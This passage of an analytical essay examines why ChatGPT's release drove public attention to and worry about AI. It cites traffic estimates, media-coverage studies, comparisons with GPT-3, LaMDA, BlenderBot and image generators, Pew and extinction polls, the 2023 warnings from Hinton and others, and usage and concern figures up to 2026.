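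The traffic estimates support his suspicion. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February* (2023) gives 616 million visits for January, or about 20 million a day, four times what Roose's sources said. If Similarweb had overstated users by the same factor, the correct number would be 25 million instead of 100 million, close to the figure from inside OpenAI. But Similarweb and Roose's sources may have defined a visit differently, and traffic was growing so fast that a week's difference in timing mattered.

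AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* accepted the figure of 100 million users for lack of a better one, but rejected the claim of a record because the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown substantially faster. The UBS analyst had said only that the bank could not remember an app growing this fast. But ChatGPT had no publicity before its release, whereas Pokémon GO had months of it.

Even 30 million is about 15 times AI Dungeon's monthly players in 2020, most of whom were not using GPT-3. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) found that people in the United States searched Google for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift, but only about a third as often as for the word game Wordle. Americans' searches for OpenAI rose about fifteenfold. Searches about AI alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, had been growing for two years, and Stewart saw no clear effect from ChatGPT. By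 late February 2023, then, many people had heard of ChatGPT, but few of them had looked for arguments about its dangers.

### The press followed two months later

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. They found an average of 132 articles a month in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 842 in the six months after, a 6.4-fold increase. In their abstract they call the increase tenfold, which doesn't match these counts. The tenfold figure may refer to the peak, or to the Indian sites, where coverage did grow about tenfold, but the monthly averages are safer to use. Those averages could still overstate the rise a little, because the researchers found the articles through Google,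 which may favour recent ones.

Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* found that online coverage picked up only in January and February 2023. In those weeks, BuzzFeed announced that it would use OpenAI's technology for its content, Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Microsoft had also agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI. Television coverage followed the same pattern, and business channels, led by CNBC, covered the subject more than general cable news did.

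The delay complicates the explanation that ChatGPT drew attention because the public could use it. Millions of people had used it by the end of December, but many editors seem to have treated it as a major story only when large companies put money into it. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told the magazine that ChatGPT also drew so much coverage because it had direct implications for journalism. Writers had worried about their jobs after the Guardian essay in 2020 too, but in 2023 their employers were adopting the technology.

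Coverage also became more alarming. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to find words about risk, harm, crime and similar subjects in sentences that mentioned AI. The share of articles with such a sentence rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and language about warnings became three times as common. Two people read 400 of the sentences. AI itself was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. Threats with no explanation of what AI might do roughly doubled.

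The counts and shares imply that about 50 articles a month used danger language before ChatGPT and about 377 did after it. Most of that increase comes from the larger number of articles. If the share using danger language had stayed at 37.7%, about 317 articles a month would still have used it.

In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) found calmer coverage. Software rated 66% of their 24,827 articles neutral and 28% positive. But at least an eighth of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, and companies' press releases about their own products are rarely negative. Coverage of regulation and security was the least positive among the main topics, and it peaked in May 2023, just after the White House met the heads of AI companies.

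### Earlier cases with part of the recipe

Several releases and news stories in the year before ChatGPT had some of its advantages but not all of them. They are the closest thing to an experiment on which advantage mattered.

| Case | Who could try it | What the public saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without a waiting list, November 2021 | Developers in supported countries | A text box on a page for developers | No obvious jump in attention |
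| LaMDA, June 2022 | Google staff | Transcripts in the press | A burst of news coverage |
| BlenderBot, August 2022 | The American public | A chat page | A flop |
| DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, by September 2022 | Almost anyone | Pictures made from typed descriptions | Wide use and a dispute over art |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Anyone in supported countries | A chat page | Tens of millions of users in two months |

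The clearest test of whether restricted access had limited GPT-3's audience came when OpenAI ended the waiting list. OpenAI addressed its announcement to developers, and few other people took up the offer, even after a model that followed instructions became the default two months later. Open access and instruction tuning were not enough to attract a wider public while GPT-3's web page was aimed at programmers.

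BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Facebook's owner Meta, had a simple page, but according to Roose it flopped. Meta also withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, after three days in November 2022 because it produced convincing nonsense. BlenderBot's failure suggests that ChatGPT's interface alone doesn't explain its success, since a chat page did little for a model that people found dull or unreliable.

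DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and Stable Diffusion, a rival that anyone could download, had simple interfaces and produced good results. Roose calls DALL-E 2 a hit with consumers. Artists objected that companies had trained such systems on their work without permission, and critics worried about pornography and propaganda. These concerns came mostly from people with a particular stake in pictures. Nearly every office worker writes, but few draw for a living, so most could enjoy image generators without worrying about their salaries.

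LaMDA was a Google chatbot that the public could not use. In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing it, believed it was sentient. He published a conversation in which it described being switched off as something like death. Google rejected his claim, put him on leave and later dismissed him. The story received worldwide coverage, which showed that a language model could get attention without a public product if the story was strange enough. GPT-3 never had a comparable story, although the Guardian essay came close.

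But readers could not test LaMDA for themselves, and most experts told them Lemoine was wrong. In February 2023, Roose published a similar long conversation, in which Bing's chatbot told him it wanted to be alive. This time some readers had access to Bing, and many more had used ChatGPT, so they had some idea of what such a conversation was like. They could also no longer dismiss the story as one engineer's delusion about a system they couldn't try.

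### From awareness to worry

The Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
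| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

More than a third of Americans were already mainly concerned about AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Many people were probably uneasy about AI in general in 2020 too, even though GPT-3 caused little alarm.

The share of people who were mainly concerned then hardly moved for 13 months, even as the pandemic receded, GPT-3's waiting list ended, Lemoine made his claims, and image generators reached the public. The December 2022 survey ran from the 12th to the 18th, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot had a few million users at most. Over the next seven and a half months, the share rose by 14 points.

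The timing fits the public-product explanation well. It fits the simplest version of crowding out much less well, because under that version worry about AI should have recovered as the virus faded. But GPT-4, the new Bing and the well-known warnings of 2023 also came between the two surveys, so the series cannot separate their effects from ChatGPT's.

Most of the people who became worried had probably never used ChatGPT. In a Pew survey from March 2023, 58% of American adults had heard of it and only 14% had tried it. A Fox News poll of voters in April, cited by Columbia Journalism Review, found that about half were not very or not at all familiar with such programs. This qualifies the public-product explanation slightly, because trying ChatGPT can't have directly frightened most of the public.

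People who had not used ChatGPT still met others who had. School districts, including New York City's, banned it to stop pupils from using it for homework, so parents could learn about it from their children's teachers. Reporters could test it before writing about it, and people could demonstrate it to colleagues at work. Like the British exam algorithm of 2020, it affected people who had never chosen to use it. Tens of thousands of developers used GPT-3, but very few teachers had to decide what to do about it.

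What people heard about AI also changed. Among Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about it, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 31% in December 2022 to 47% the following summer. This suggests that the warnings had an effect beyond raising awareness, since awareness alone should not have much changed the views of people who were already well aware. However, the group had grown in the meantime, and newcomers may have been more anxious than the enthusiasts who had followed AI for years.

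### What polls on extinction measured

Pew asked about AI in daily life, so its results don't show how many people feared human extinction. Monmouth University asked about that more directly in late January 2023 and found that 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. The famous warnings of that spring came after the poll, so they can't explain the result. But the two polls were eight years apart, and nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise happened in ChatGPT's first two months.

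In early April, after the warnings began, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. In May, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. The two figures do not show a trend because the polls asked different questions, and a threat to civilisation is a looser idea than extinction and easier to agree with.

Worry also looks much larger when a poll mentions only one danger. The research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans that spring which of five causes was most likely to lead to human extinction. About 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. Evidently, many people would call extinction from AI worrying when asked about it, but few saw it as the main threat.

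### The warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind language models, announced on 1 May that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

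Nothing like this followed GPT-3 in 2020, when specialists who feared much stronger systems mostly discussed them among themselves. Hinton's case gives some support to the idea that the warnings caused the public's concern and ChatGPT only happened to come first. He had worked at Google for a decade and had seen its unreleased models, and he said their progress was part of what changed his mind. He might well have spoken out in 2023 even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

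Without ChatGPT, Hinton would have had a smaller audience. Hawking and Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, and their warnings produced headlines but no comparable political response. By May 2023, a reporter could describe Hinton as someone who had helped create the technology in ChatGPT, and many readers knew what ChatGPT was. The pause letter depended even more directly on the new products. It objected to a race between laboratories that ChatGPT had made much faster, and it called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

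ChatGPT most likely got the public to pay attention to AI, and people then learned what to fear from the warnings. This would also explain why Google searches about AI alignment showed no clear response to ChatGPT in its first three months, while frightening coverage was common by May. The order of events fits this explanation, but there is no case with a different order to compare it with. If the letter had come out in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, pollsters might have learned how much a warning could achieve without a chatbot.

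### Was the public product really the cause?

ChatGPT was also much better than the GPT-3 of 2020. If OpenAI had put the original model on a free web page that June, it would probably have drawn more attention, but nothing like ChatGPT's audience. Visitors might have typed a question and received a list of further questions. Some would have been astonished, as some of Project December's customers were, but many would have left, as BlenderBot's users did.

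ChatGPT was only a modest improvement over the models OpenAI was selling in the autumn of 2022, which had drawn little public notice. The public-product explanation is therefore stronger for 2022 than for 2020, when OpenAI had neither a model that ordinary people could easily use nor a web page where they could use it. OpenAI could have closed part of that gap sooner, since it had an early version of InstructGPT on its API by January 2021.

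The easing of the pandemic is a less convincing rival explanation. Most of the easing took place between November 2021 and December 2022, when concern did not rise. *What Was ChatGPT?*, from the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, even argues that the pandemic helped ChatGPT, because people who had spent years isolated wanted something to talk to. It notes that 2022 included some of the deadliest days of COVID-19 and that many people were still lonely and depressed. This is plausible for some users, but it would not explain why tens of millions tried the same website within two months. The newsletter's figures on companionship come from later surveys, in which only 9% of users reported using ChatGPT for casual conversation and company, and the early screenshots are full of jokes, poems and computer code.

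Competition between large companies increased press coverage of ChatGPT. Google declared a "code red" over the chatbot, Google and Microsoft announced Bard and the new Bing within days of each other, and the heaviest coverage followed. However, the race was largely a result of ChatGPT's popularity. Microsoft had licensed GPT-3 in September 2020, and Google had its own language models then, but without a popular product neither company had much reason to hurry. Fear of rivals had also led OpenAI's executives to rush ChatGPT out, which may explain why it appeared in November 2022 and not a few months later.

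### Use and concern in 2026

ChatGPT's audience has grown much larger since then. Altman said it had 100 million weekly users in November 2023. Sensor Tower estimated that the app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by the statistics site DemandSage. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of US adults who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023. It also reports that 24% of US adults use some chatbot every day, while 51% do not use chatbots at all.

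Concern about AI has not grown with use. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited was 52% in the summer of 2023 and 52% in June 2026, though the models became much more capable in between. If trying a chatbot had made each new user worried, the figure should have kept rising. Some people may have become calmer with familiarity while others grew more anxious, and the total would not show either change. The share who are more excited than concerned has fallen to 9%, half what it was in 2021.

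Much of the worry is about jobs. Pew Research Center found that Americans' fear of job losses was rising in 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a survey of 37 countries that found both concern and excitement about AI in general, but pessimism about its effects on employment and economic inequality.
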